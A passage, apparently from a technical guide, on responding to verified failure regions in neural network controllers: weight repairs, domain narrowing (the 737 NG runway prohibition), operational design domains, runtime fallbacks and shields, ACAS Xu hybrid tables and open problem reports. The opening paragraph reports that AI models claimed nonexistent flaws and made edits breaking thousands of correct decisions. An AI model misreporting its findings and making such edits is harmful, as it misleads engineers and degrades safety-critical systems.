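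Edits based on a wrong diagnosis did far more damage. In one network, the model missed the planted flaw, reported a different one that didn't exist, and broke 1,181 correct decisions by changing one parameter. In a healthy network, it reported a nonexistent flaw and broke 2,018 correct decisions by changing two parameters. It gave both answers after the time limit, when the experimenters had asked for a final verdict. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, also reported a nonexistent flaw in a healthy network and broke 249 decisions.

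The number of changed parameters is therefore a poor measure of risk. A short edit is easier for a physicist to read, but changing one weight can affect every output. Finding a repair that changes at most a fixed number of parameters is also hard in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* conjectures that it is harder than the NP-complete problem of finding a counterexample, because each candidate edit has to work for all inputs.

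Several repairs that worked in the main tests failed in 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use to save time. To build sharp new rules out of existing neurons, the model had written weights as large as 20 million, but the most common 16-bit format can't hold numbers above 65,504. Every edit with a weight of 100,000 or more failed. In most of these cases the score became undefined for every request, and the network sent all of them to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist, which lowered accuracy to 24.8%.

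Large weights cause the same problem as the steep edges of a local patch, because both make a correction sharp by multiplying small differences. Developers can limit the weights an edit may use, but they still need to test the patched network with the same arithmetic it will run in. For networks this small, a complete verifier could also check the edited network against the written rules on every permitted input, which would have caught both wrong edits before anyone used them.

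## Excluding the regions from the permitted inputs

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and forbid its use on the inputs where it fails. This response, called domain narrowing, needs no new software, so it can take effect within days. Aviation regulators use it for ordinary software faults, as they did for a display fault in the Boeing 737.

### Seven forbidden runways

In three incidents in 2019, all six main displays went blank on Boeing 737 NG aircraft flying into Barrow, Alaska, after the crew selected an instrument approach to the runway there. The displays stayed blank until someone selected a different runway. The standby display and the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's forward view, kept working.

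The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the fault in a binding order to operators, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019). Investigators had traced it to a combination of software versions in the display electronics and the flight management computer. It occurred only on runways with a true heading of 270 degrees, and only at certain latitudes and longitudes. Seven runways in the world, in the United States, Colombia and Guyana, met these criteria.

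The FAA gave operators 14 days to add a flight manual page prohibiting crews from selecting any of the seven runways on aircraft with the faulty combination. It estimated that this would take one hour and cost $85 per aircraft, for 1,739 aircraft registered in the United States. Airlines with scheduled flights to the affected airports had already removed the faulty display software, so the prohibition was aimed at unscheduled diversions and business jets.

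The FAA called this an interim measure. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), which took effect on 28 October 2024, required corrected display software at a cost of up to $1,145 per aircraft. An operator may delete the prohibition from its manuals only when it has updated its entire affected fleet, so pilots who fly several aircraft don't have to remember which ones still have the fault.

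Southwest Airlines objected that the new software was incompatible with a head-up display on 15% of its fleet, so it would have to disable those displays. Southwest and Boeing pointed out that an older version of the display software, Block Point 06, did not contain the fault. The FAA agreed and exempted aircraft with that version. Without the exemption, the repair would have disabled the kind of display that had kept working at Barrow. Developers who compare a repair with a prohibition should count such losses among the repair's disadvantages.

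Another operator, Pegasus Airlines, asked the FAA to state that the 2024 requirements applied only to operation at the seven runways. The FAA refused, because every affected aircraft needs the new software wherever it flies.

### When a prohibition works

The runway prohibition worked as a stopgap because it met four conditions. Pilots could understand it, since the list of seven runways fit on one page of a manual. They could tell when they were about to break it, because the failure began only when they selected a runway. The FAA could enforce it through the flight manual, whose limitations crews must follow. Operators lost little by obeying it.

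Even a clear prohibition depends on people following it. If the prohibition prevents a fraction *q* of the entries that would otherwise occur, the exposure of the region falls from *E* to (1 − *q*)*E*. At *q* = 99%, one in a hundred of those entries still happens, and it may happen when a crew has diverted to an unfamiliar airport in poor weather and has many other things to check.

A design constraint avoids this weakness by making the forbidden input impossible. For instance, an engineer could remove the seven approaches from the navigation database so no crew could select them, or fit a drone with a speed limiter. The developer then has to show that the constraint works, which is usually easier than showing that every operator will comply.

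The seven runways were also an unusually convenient failure region because they form a short, exact list. The FAA could have banned all runways with a heading of 270 degrees, but that over-approximation would have closed many harmless runways. Few neural network failure maps can be written as an exact list this short.

### Thousands of boxes and one rule

Suppose a network receives the speeds of two aircraft, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and fails whenever they differ by no more than 0.01. The failing inputs form a thin diagonal strip that takes up 1.99% of the input space. A mapping tool that uses boxes 0.001 wide needs about 21,000 of them to cover the strip. No pilot could follow such a list, so the developer has to find a simpler rule that covers all the boxes.

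| Rule | Share of the square excluded | Safe inputs lost |
|---|---|---|
| One enclosing box | 100% | 98.0% |
| 4 boxes along the diagonal | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| 10 boxes | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| 100 boxes | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| One limit on the difference in speed | 2.0% | 0% |

Adding boxes reduces the loss but soon makes the rule too long to remember. The last row does better because it uses a quantity that matches the shape of the failure. Before enclosing the boxes, a developer should therefore look for such quantities, for example differences between inputs, ratios or times to collision.

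After choosing a rule, the developer should run the verifier again on all the inputs the rule still permits. The speed rule leaves two polytopes, one on each side of the strip, so two queries are enough. If the verifier proves the property on both, the guarantee no longer depends on the 21,000 labels in the map.

The percentages in the table measure shares of input volume, not how often aircraft encounter those inputs. If most aircraft in a region cruise at similar speeds, the 2% strip could contain a large part of the traffic.

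The speed rule has a further problem, since the pilot controls only one of the two speeds. Let *c* stand for the inputs that the operator controls and *e* for the rest. To be certain of staying out of the failure region F, the operator has to avoid every value in

{c : (c, e) ∈ F for some possible e}.

For the diagonal strip, this set contains every speed, because the other aircraft might be flying at the same speed as the drone, so prohibiting the set would ground the drone.

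Scattered failures have the same effect even when they are tiny. For example, 200 boxes with sides of 0.02, placed at random in a five-dimensional domain, together fill less than a millionth of the volume. Each box covers about 2% of the possible values of the drone's own speed, so a given speed lies outside all 200 boxes with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. An operator who controls only that speed would lose about 98% of its range. With 20,000 such boxes, practically no permitted speed would remain.

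Narrowing the permitted inputs suits a network whose failures all fall within a certain range of an input that the operator controls. If all the boxes lie in the top 5% of the drone's own speed range, a lower speed limit excludes them, however many there are. If the boxes depend on how the intruder approaches, the operator can't keep the drone out of them by prohibiting them, but an onboard computer could still recognise them and ignore the network's output there.

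### States that lead into a region

People can avoid a prohibited runway by not selecting it, but a moving vehicle can enter a failure region through momentum alone. Suppose the braking car from the losing-set example has a controller that is unreliable when an obstacle is between 50 and 60 metres ahead. If the car is 80 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second, it is still outside the region, but it needs 40 metres to stop, so it will enter the region even if it brakes immediately.

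To keep the car out, the rule has to forbid every approach with a distance *d* greater than 60 metres and less than

60 + v²/10

metres, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and v²/10 is the stopping distance. The boundary lies at 100 metres for a speed of 20 and at 150 metres for a speed of 30. A developer can compute the set for more complicated systems by working backwards from the failure region, much as for the losing set but with the failure region in place of the accident.

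This calculation assumes that someone will brake in time. If the network is driving and nobody intervenes, the rule must also exclude every state from which the network's actions lead into the failure region. It may then be easier to restrict the starting states so that no state reachable from them is in the region.

Excluding a failure region sometimes leaves no useful starting states. A car that has to stop 10 metres from an obstacle must pass through the distances between 50 and 60 metres on every approach. If the failure region covers those distances, excluding it would mean never using the controller for its purpose, so the developer has to repair the network or give control to something else there.

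### Operational design domains in aviation

Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its *operational design domain* (ODD). Narrowing the permitted inputs shrinks this domain. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define an operational domain for the whole system, together with its operating limitations, and a more detailed ODD for the machine learning component. The ODD guides the collection of training data and the monitoring of inputs in service.

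A failure map describes regions in terms of the network's inputs, so they belong to the ODD. But pilots and operators work with the limitations of the whole system, so to forbid a region, the developer has to translate it into conditions that people or equipment can observe. EASA allows the range of one operating parameter to depend on another, so a domain could include a rule such as the limit on the difference in speed.

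EASA does not prescribe a form for these definitions. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, proposes tables for both levels and applies them to an open-source collision avoidance system. A table with one fixed range per input can describe only a single box, so a developer who wants to exclude a region from the middle of the box needs additional entries for dependencies between inputs. A later journal article, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), reports that there is still only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned component.

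Monitoring is simplest for conditions that ordinary instruments can measure. Torens and Gupta (2025) list altitude range, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geographical boundary as possible limits for an aviation component, and give daytime operation from 10 am to 2 pm as an example. They say the certification guidance requires environmental conditions to be monitored during operation. A monitor for these limits compares a few measurements with fixed thresholds. A monitor for 20,000 boxes would have to search the whole list at every decision, and sensor errors could put an input on the wrong side of a boundary.

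Developers also have to show that they have checked all of the remaining domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide each input range into bins and consider every combination of bins. They discard a combination only if it is provably impossible or not critical. For example, a large difference in altitude can't lead to a conflict if the aircraft are seconds from their closest point. In a case study of a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, discarding these combinations reduced the space to be checked by about 60%. The method then lists the combinations that no test has reached, so engineers can run new scenarios there.

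Removing an impossible combination of inputs has no downside, because no aircraft will encounter it. If a combination is possible but unsafe, removing it creates a prohibition that somebody has to enforce. The definition of the domain should list the two kinds of exclusion separately, or a later reader may mistake a prohibition for a physical impossibility and leave it unenforced. Stefani and colleagues also consider excluding very unlikely combinations, but only if the certification authority agrees.

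In their method, a combination counts as covered once a single data point falls in it. They stress that coverage is necessary but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. A verifier can give stronger evidence by proving the property for every input in the combination. Any combination without a proof then becomes a candidate for exclusion.

EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined this use of verifiers in a joint project. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods can help show that a learned model is stable, robust and behaves as intended. The team demonstrated these methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. It recommended no particular tools and found that scalability needed further work. The project's report also proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough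 examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, the demonstration covered only combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and the team judged the coverage by eye.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper does not cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of the controllers in research on failure regions. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) adds it, along with systems that operate without a person present. EASA is also turning its guidance into formal specifications. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned to follow its general proposal of November 2025 with another in 2026 for the individual areas of aviation. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask each applicant what the system should not be used for. A developer can use a failure map as a precise starting point for the answer.

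### Use restrictions for road vehicles

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. A network that gives unsafe outputs on part of its domain creates this kind of hazard. The standard applies to everything from driver assistance to fully automated driving, and its measures for reducing risk include functional restrictions, changes to the system, and handing authority to the driver.

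An earlier version, ISO (2019), gives examples of what a restriction can look like:

- A lane-keeping system reduces its steering interventions when it can't clearly detect the lane.
- When low sun blinds the camera, the vehicle continues with limited authority, using radar and other sensors.
- When a snowstorm blinds all the sensors, the vehicle asks the driver to take over.

In these examples the vehicle detects the condition itself. An airline can train its crews on a new page in the manual, but a carmaker can't expect millions of drivers to learn a list of exceptions. The 2019 version mentions user manuals only as a way to reduce foreseeable misuse. It also requires developers to estimate how each measure affects the intended function. In the 737 case, that effect is the lost use.

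The same version warns against relying on a low average risk across a fleet. Its example is a structure that always makes an automatic emergency braking system brake too hard. Few cars may pass it, but someone who lives nearby may pass it every day. Such a location is a good candidate for exclusion because the developer can mark it on a map and the vehicle can recognise it before arriving, as a crew can recognise a forbidden runway.

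These documents differ in force, and several are under revision:

| Document | Published | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FAA directive on 737 NG displays | September 2024 | Binding since 28 October 2024; replaced the 2019 directive |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, without the force of a rule |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August; still listed as proposed |
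| EASA's general AI specifications (NPA 2025-07) | November 2025 | Proposal |
| EASA and Collins Aerospace report | April 2023 | Research report, with no regulatory force |
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | Current edition; ISO began work on a draft revision in July 2026 |
| Preliminary version of ISO 21448 | January 2019 | Withdrawn |

### Looking for safe conditions at Boeing

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and other engineers from Boeing and Imperial College London used a verifier to look for the conditions in which two aircraft neural networks operate safely. One network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It estimates the probability of a collision from the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle. If the estimate exceeds 75%, the system abandons the landing.

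The team took 50 simulated situations that had ended in a collision and 50 that had not, all of which the network had classified correctly. The verifier checked whether the network's classification could change if every input varied by up to a given amount. All 50 safe situations passed at the largest variation, 1.5. Two of the collision situations failed at a variation of 0.05, and five failed at 1.5. Each check took less than a second.

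When Kouvaros and colleagues varied one input at a time by up to 1, changing the other vehicle's speed caused three failures, and changing each of the remaining seven inputs caused one. They suggest that a slower vehicle might avoid the collision, in which case the network's changed answer would be correct. Before forbidding any inputs because of these failures, a developer would have to simulate the altered situations to see whether a collision still occurs.

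Such results can support a limit on sensor error. If a decision holds for all variations up to a certain size, it also holds for measurement errors up to that size, and engineers can test a sensor's accuracy before the aircraft flies. But the proofs cover only inputs near 100 sampled situations. To set a limit for the whole domain, the developer would also need proofs for the areas in between.

The other network classified objects in colour images of 255 × 255 pixels and had about 100,000 neurons. The team tested 20 images and limited each check to two hours.

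| Largest change to each pixel value | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

These limits can't serve as an operating rule, because no pilot can tell whether an image's pixels differ by less than 0.001 from those of a verified image. Kouvaros and colleagues call for richer properties, such as robustness to changes in contrast or colour saturation. An instrument could measure contrast before the aircraft relies on the classifier, so a proof over a range of contrasts could become an enforceable limit.

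## Abstaining at run time and handing over to a fallback

When an operator can't keep the system out of a failure region, an onboard computer can detect that the system is in the region and *abstain*, handing control to a fallback. The fallback may be a simpler controller, a stored table, a fixed procedure such as stopping, or a person.

At each decision, the system follows the same procedure:

1. Test whether the current input lies in a listed region. If it doesn't, use the network's output.
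2. If it does, withhold the network's output.
3. Let the fallback choose the action.
4. Return control to the network once the input has left the region by a set margin.

The list should include the undecided regions.

### Simplex and ASTM F3269

Engineers used this arrangement long before anyone verified neural networks. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can. A decision module lets the complex controller run only while the simple one could still recover the system. The safety argument depends on the module and the simple controller, so developers can update the complex controller without redoing it.

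The module needs the set of states from which the simple controller keeps the system safe. This set usually excludes some states outside the losing set, because recovery depends on what that particular controller can do.

Simplex monitors the state of the system and doesn't need a list of the complex controller's errors. With a failure map, its decision module can also reject a bad output before it moves the system towards danger.

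ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), also known as F3269, applies the same idea to aircraft. It covers functions that developers can't certify by the usual methods, including machine learning. NASA traces the standard, first published in 2017, to its own research on drones, in which several monitors watched for hazards such as terrain and the edge of the permitted area. Four components surround the uncertified function:

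- an input manager, which checks that the sensor data are valid and consistent;
- a safety monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by the function or the aircraft;
- a switch, which passes on one source of commands;
- one or more recovery functions, which keep the aircraft in a safe state.

Developers have to build these four components as rigorously as the aircraft's safety assessment requires. A failure map would become part of the safety monitor. A situation counts as covered under the standard only if the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it, so a complete map is of little use in regions with no working fallback.

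### Verification-guided shielding

A shield checks the network's action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Running one at every decision takes time, and Corsi and colleagues use a failure map to run it only where necessary. This is a milder form of abstention, since the network's action still takes effect inside a listed region if it passes the shield's check. The method has five steps:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling tool, divides the input domain into boxes and labels them safe or unsafe.
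2. The complete verifier Marabou checks every box labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering algorithm merges unsafe boxes into fewer, larger regions.
4. A solver encodes these regions as a logical formula and simplifies it.
5. A synthesis tool builds the shield from the safety requirements. At run time, the system activates it only when the input lies in an unsafe region.

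In Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task, the first two steps left about 60,000 unsafe boxes per network. Searching that list can take longer than running the network. Checking an input against every box takes at least 60,000 comparisons, even if each check stops at the first input variable that is out of range, while running an ACAS Xu network takes only about 13,000 multiplications.

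Clustering may enlarge the unsafe set but must never shrink it. Suppose two unsafe boxes cover the ranges 0 to 0.10 and 0.12 to 0.20 of one input. Merging them into one range from 0 to 0.20 adds the safe strip between 0.10 and 0.12, where the shield will run unnecessarily. Ending the merged range at 0.19 would leave the network unchecked between 0.19 and 0.20, where it may fail.

Corsi and colleagues tested five of their best Particle World networks without a shield. None collided in 100 random trials, yet all five failed formal verification. In later runs without a shield, the collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62%. These rates are compatible with the earlier trials, because a network that collides in 0.62% of trials has about an even chance of completing 100 without a collision. There were no collisions when the shield was always on.

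The next table shows what the map saved. Run times are multiples of the time without a shield, and each range covers five networks.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Shield only in mapped regions | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Decisions on which the limited shield ran | 28.6% to 44.5% | 1.3% to 61.7% |
| Evidence for the unshielded regions | Proof | Sampling only |

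In Mapless Navigation, a robot has to reach a target using only its local sensors. Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step for this task to save time, so those runs had only ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee. They also omitted the fourth step from the timed runs of both tasks, because checking the formula was slightly slower than checking the regions.

Most of the remaining shield calls in Particle World were probably unnecessary. When the shield was always on, it changed only 5.3% to 11% of the actions, while the limited shield still ran on a far larger share of decisions. A more precise map would reduce the number of unnecessary calls.

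Searching the list also takes time. One Mapless Navigation network needed the shield on 1.3% of decisions, which should have raised the run time by about 5%, but the measured increase was 60%. The search probably accounts for most of the difference.

Whether a 14-fold increase matters depends on the time available. If a network takes 0.1 milliseconds, the shielded system takes 1.4, which is fast enough for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. Building the shield may be harder than meeting the time limit, because developers need a model of how the system moves and have to write its safety requirements in logic. The shield's action will meet those requirements, but it may not be the best of the safe actions.

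### The original table as the fallback

ACAS Xu already has a natural fallback, the score table that its networks imitate. The networks can't replace the table without a safeguard. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together and found that the compressed early prototype was unsafe. But if the networks reproduce most of the table correctly, a hybrid system can store only the parts they get wrong.

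Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed such a hybrid. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table. The network passes on a box if every advisory it can give there matches the table's advisory at one or more of the corners:

advisories of the network on the box ⊆ advisories of the table on the box.

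An approximate verifier, DeepPoly, settled the easier boxes in about 15 minutes. Exact verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours on the rest, depending on the network. The system stores the table's entries for every box without a proof and uses them when the input falls in one of these boxes. Otherwise, it uses the network.

To keep the problem manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft speeds and set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. In the presentation *CertifAI*, team member Pagetti (2023) reports that the networks passed the check on 84% to 94% of the boxes, so the table has to cover the other 6% to 16%. With variable speeds there were about 36 million boxes, and two networks passed the check on roughly 93% of them. Checking took three days for one of these networks and 29 days for the other.

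These percentages are shares of boxes, so they are a poor guide to how often the fallback acts in a dangerous encounter. When the intruder is far away, the correct advisory is nearly always "clear of conflict", which is easy to learn. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the original networks with the tables point by point. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where no turn was necessary, but in only 57% to 70% of those that required one. A hybrid built on these networks would use its fallback most often when a collision was possible.

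Published estimates of the memory saved also vary. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the networks in the 2021 design at 122 to 218 MB and the stored parts of the table at no more than 162 kB, compared with at least 4 GiB for the full table. Boniol and colleagues report at least 65 MB for each of the five tables, compared with 944 MB uncompressed.

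Christensen and colleagues also built hybrids for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that advise on turns and on climbs or descents.

| System | Points covered by the networks | Points covered by the stored table | Size of networks | Size of stored table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 99.65% | 0.35% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 2.23% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both hybrids are far smaller than 4 GiB, but that figure is for a much larger system. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million. A plain list of advisories, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, each less than the corresponding hybrid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB.

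Their guarantee is also narrower than the one for boxes, because they compared the networks with the table only at the grid points. The system rounds each input to the nearest grid point before using it. The 2021 design also has proofs for all the inputs between the points.

A developer who can make the fallback small enough may not need the network at all. Boniol and colleagues stored the tables' advisories as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests that share repeated parts. The diagrams reproduce every advisory exactly and need only 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table. But they don't store the scores behind the advisories, which ACAS Xu has to combine when there are several intruders, so they can't yet handle those encounters.

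The diagrams also made it easy to check the tables. Four of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties failed on at least one table. Some of these failures may be acceptable, as with the networks' failures on property 2. But a proof that a hybrid matches its table does not show that the table is safe, so the developer has to check the fallback against the same properties as the network.

### Fallbacks that can't help or start too late

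Some regions have no safe fallback. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft about to land can't stop in mid-air. No fallback can help where a region overlaps the losing set, the states from which no controller can guarantee safety. The developer should verify the fallback controller from every state in which it might take over. If the fallback fails verification, the system has to switch earlier, or the developer has to repair the network or exclude the states that lead into the region.

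A fallback that is safe in principle may still start too late. In the 2017 edition of F3269, the total delay includes the time needed to read the sensors, make the decision and start the recovery, plus the time the recovery takes to work. The monitor has to trigger early enough to allow for all of this, and the developer may add a safety buffer.

The car from the losing-set example, closing at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres if it brakes immediately. Suppose that the fallback takes half a second to start braking and the network accelerates at 2 metres per second squared in the meantime. The gap shrinks by 10.25 metres and the closing speed rises to 21 metres per second, so braking at 5 metres per second squared then takes

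21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres.

The handover must therefore begin while the gap is still more than 54 metres. If the fallback is a person who needs three seconds to react, the same calculation gives 137 metres.

### Measurement errors and repeated switching

To allow for sensor errors, the developer should widen every listed box. If the measured value of each variable *i* differs from the true value by at most eᵢ, each side [lᵢ, uᵢ] becomes

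[lᵢ − eᵢ, uᵢ + eᵢ].

If the true state lies in the original box, the measured state always lies in the wider one. However, widening makes small boxes much larger relative to their original size. If a five-dimensional box has sides of 0.02, widening it by 0.01 in each direction doubles every side and multiplies the volume by 32. Many of the wider boxes will overlap, so it makes sense to widen them before clustering.

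Wider boxes don't help if sensor error moves the input outside the property's domain. Suppose a property requires a turn when an intruder is within 1,000 metres. If the true distance is 990 metres and the sensor reads 1,010, the property places no requirement on the network's output, so the map shows no failure at that reading. Before computing the map, the developer has to extend the property's range by the largest sensor error. If that is 20 metres, the
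 range becomes 1,020 metres.

Control may also switch back and forth at the boundary of a failure region. For example, the fallback may steer a drone out of the region, and the network may then take over and steer it back in. Two thresholds prevent the fastest switching. The fallback could take over when an obstacle is less than 60 metres away and return control only when the distance has stayed above 70 metres for two seconds.

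The developer also has to check what happens when control returns from the fallback to the network, just as at the border of a patched area. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory determines which network runs next, so an advisory from the fallback may activate a different network with its own failure regions.

The 2017 edition of F3269 treats repeated recoveries during one mission as a possible sign that the uncertified function isn't working properly. It allows recoveries to be temporary or to last until the flight ends. A developer could combine the two, for instance by making the third recovery permanent. The developer can also log the handovers to get the counts needed to check the exposure estimates.

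### Handing control to a person

ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but a person needs time to notice the alert, understand the situation and act. Someone who has watched the network work correctly for hours may need longer than someone who has been steering. Frequent false alarms make the delay worse and, according to the 2017 edition, undermine users' confidence. The limited shield in Particle World ran on more than a quarter of all decisions, which is too often for a pilot to take its place.

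In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a hypothetical system that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis. If the system detects a "do not enter" sign, it first warns the crew, then brakes automatically if they don't react. The pilot can override both actions. Safety therefore doesn't depend on how quickly the crew respond. When a network abstains, an automatic fallback can likewise hold the vehicle in a safe state until a person is ready to take over.

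### Proved maps and confidence scores

Many systems have no map and use a confidence score to decide when to abstain. A classifier typically converts its outputs into numbers that add up to 1, and the system ignores the classifier's answer if the largest number is below a threshold such as 0.9. This takes almost no extra computation and works for images and other inputs that are too large to map. But the score comes from the same network that makes the errors, so a wrong answer can have a high score.

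Suppose a network gets 50 of 10,000 test inputs wrong, and a threshold on the score rejects 500 inputs, including 40 of the errors. The error rate among the accepted inputs falls from 0.5% to about 0.1%, which may be a worthwhile improvement. But ten errors remain, and the score doesn't show which accepted inputs they are. If the test had found no errors among the 9,500 accepted inputs, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.03%, but only for independent inputs from the same source as the test data. The claim would not cover inputs chosen by an adversary, who would look for accepted inputs that the network gets wrong.

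Another kind of monitor rejects inputs that look unlike the training data. Pagetti points out that this is a different task from detecting errors. A network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can discard good answers and let bad ones through. She also notes that many studies compare monitors using measures that don't depend on a threshold, although the choice of threshold is critical in use. Developers should therefore choose the threshold first and test the monitor at that threshold on new data.

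A proved map gives a guarantee for every input outside the listed regions, however rare the input is and whoever chose it. The guarantee covers only the properties the developer wrote down, so a score can still help with faults that none of them describes. The system can use both methods by abstaining when an input is in a listed region or has a low score. It must abstain in a listed region even if the score is high. The extra abstentions from low scores do not weaken the map's guarantee as long as the fallback is safe on those inputs too.

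## Accepting a known failure under certification rules

The remaining response is to release the network with the failure still in it and record why it is tolerable. Aviation authorities allow this for ordinary software. An applicant doesn't have to remove every known defect before approval, but must record and rate each one and explain why the aircraft is still safe. Defects found after approval can also stay for a time, as the 737 NG display fault did under the runway prohibition.

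### Open problem reports

Developers of aircraft systems file a problem report when they find anomalous behaviour, a departure from their development plans, or a flaw in their records. A report still open when the authority approves the product is an *open problem report* (OPR). The FAA's AC 20-189, *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), and EASA's nearly identical *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) explain how to handle OPRs. They cover electronic systems, including software, that could contribute to a failure condition rated major or worse. Neither is mandatory, but an applicant who prefers another method must get the authority to accept it.

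The two agencies wrote the guidance together because earlier documents treated systems, software and electronic hardware inconsistently. Industry welcomed it. EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2020) reports that none of the 420 comments on the draft and on a companion hardware document opposed the proposal.

A problem report passes through four states: recorded, classified, resolved and closed. It counts as resolved once the developer has corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified the result, but it closes only after a formal review. The report on a patched failure region therefore stays open until someone has reviewed the proof.

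Each OPR also belongs to one of four classes. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example for a collision avoidance network |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A problem that may lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or affect compliance with operating rules | A region where the network omits a turn that the drone needs |
| Functional | Any other problem that may affect how the product works | A region where the network advises needless weak turns |
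| Process | A departure from the development process that cannot affect safety or function | A late review of training data that turned out to be correct |
| Life-cycle data | A flaw in a development record, with no process problem behind it | A wrong version number in the description of the map |

If a problem fits several classes, the applicant has to choose the highest. EASA gives the example of a requirement that wasn't fully verified because of a process deficiency. The applicant can't classify this as "process", because its effect on safety is unknown, and has to classify it as significant or functional. An undecided region also leaves a requirement incompletely verified, so by the same reasoning it belongs in the same classes as a failing region.

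### Which mitigations count

A mitigation can lower a problem's class. For example, a significant problem may become a functional one if a fallback reliably handles the failure region. A company can count mitigations it controls if it documents them. It can count another company's mitigation only if it has validated the mitigation with that company and the mitigation remains acceptable under the product's approval.

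Suppliers often don't know how an aircraft will use their equipment. If a problem could be either functional or significant depending on the installation, they have to classify it as significant. EASA gives the example of a loss of thrust, which counts as a minor effect on the engine but may be much worse for the aircraft. The engine maker has to classify the problem as significant unless it can confirm that the effect on the aircraft is no more than minor. The supplier of an advisory network is in a similar position, because a wrong turn advisory may matter little when a pilot can see the intruder but much more on a drone with no pilot on board.

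The applicant then assesses whether each OPR requires any operating restrictions and whether it is connected to other OPRs. For significant and functional problems, the applicant also has to look for the underlying technical cause.

A significant problem should be resolved before approval unless mitigation or justification is sufficient to show that its effect on safety is acceptable. Because justification alone can be sufficient, the authority could accept a failure without any changes if the applicant shows that its effect is acceptable. Neither agency defines "sufficient", so the applicant may have to agree with the authority on what it means.

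### A failure region written up as a report

The network, companies and figures in the example OPR below are fictional. The supplier of a collision avoidance unit has written it for the manufacturer seeking approval of a drone. The OPR uses the fields that the FAA and EASA ask for.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification | OPR-0147 |
| Affected item | Turn-advisory network 12 of 45, version 3.2 |
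| Title | Turn advisory too weak for some oncoming intruders |
| Description | The network advises a weak right turn where the requirement calls for a strong one. The drone passes about 100 feet closer to the intruder than it should. |
| Conditions | Intruder 4,000 to 4,300 feet away, 7 to 9 degrees left of straight ahead, flying within 1 degree of the opposite direction; drone at 200 to 230 feet per second, intruder at 300 to 350 |
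| Class | Significant: a reduced safety margin that could amount to a major failure condition |
| Related reports | OPR-0146 and OPR-0148, neighbouring regions of the same network |
| Technical cause | Probably too few training points near the boundary between weak and strong turns |
| Justification | In 100,000 simulated encounters starting in the region, the aircraft stayed at least 540 feet apart; a near collision means less than 500. No encounter in 400,000 hours of recorded traffic entered the region. |
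| Mitigations not counted | The remote pilot's traffic display, which the drone manufacturer has not yet validated |
| Operating restrictions | None proposed, because the operator can't control the intruder's position |

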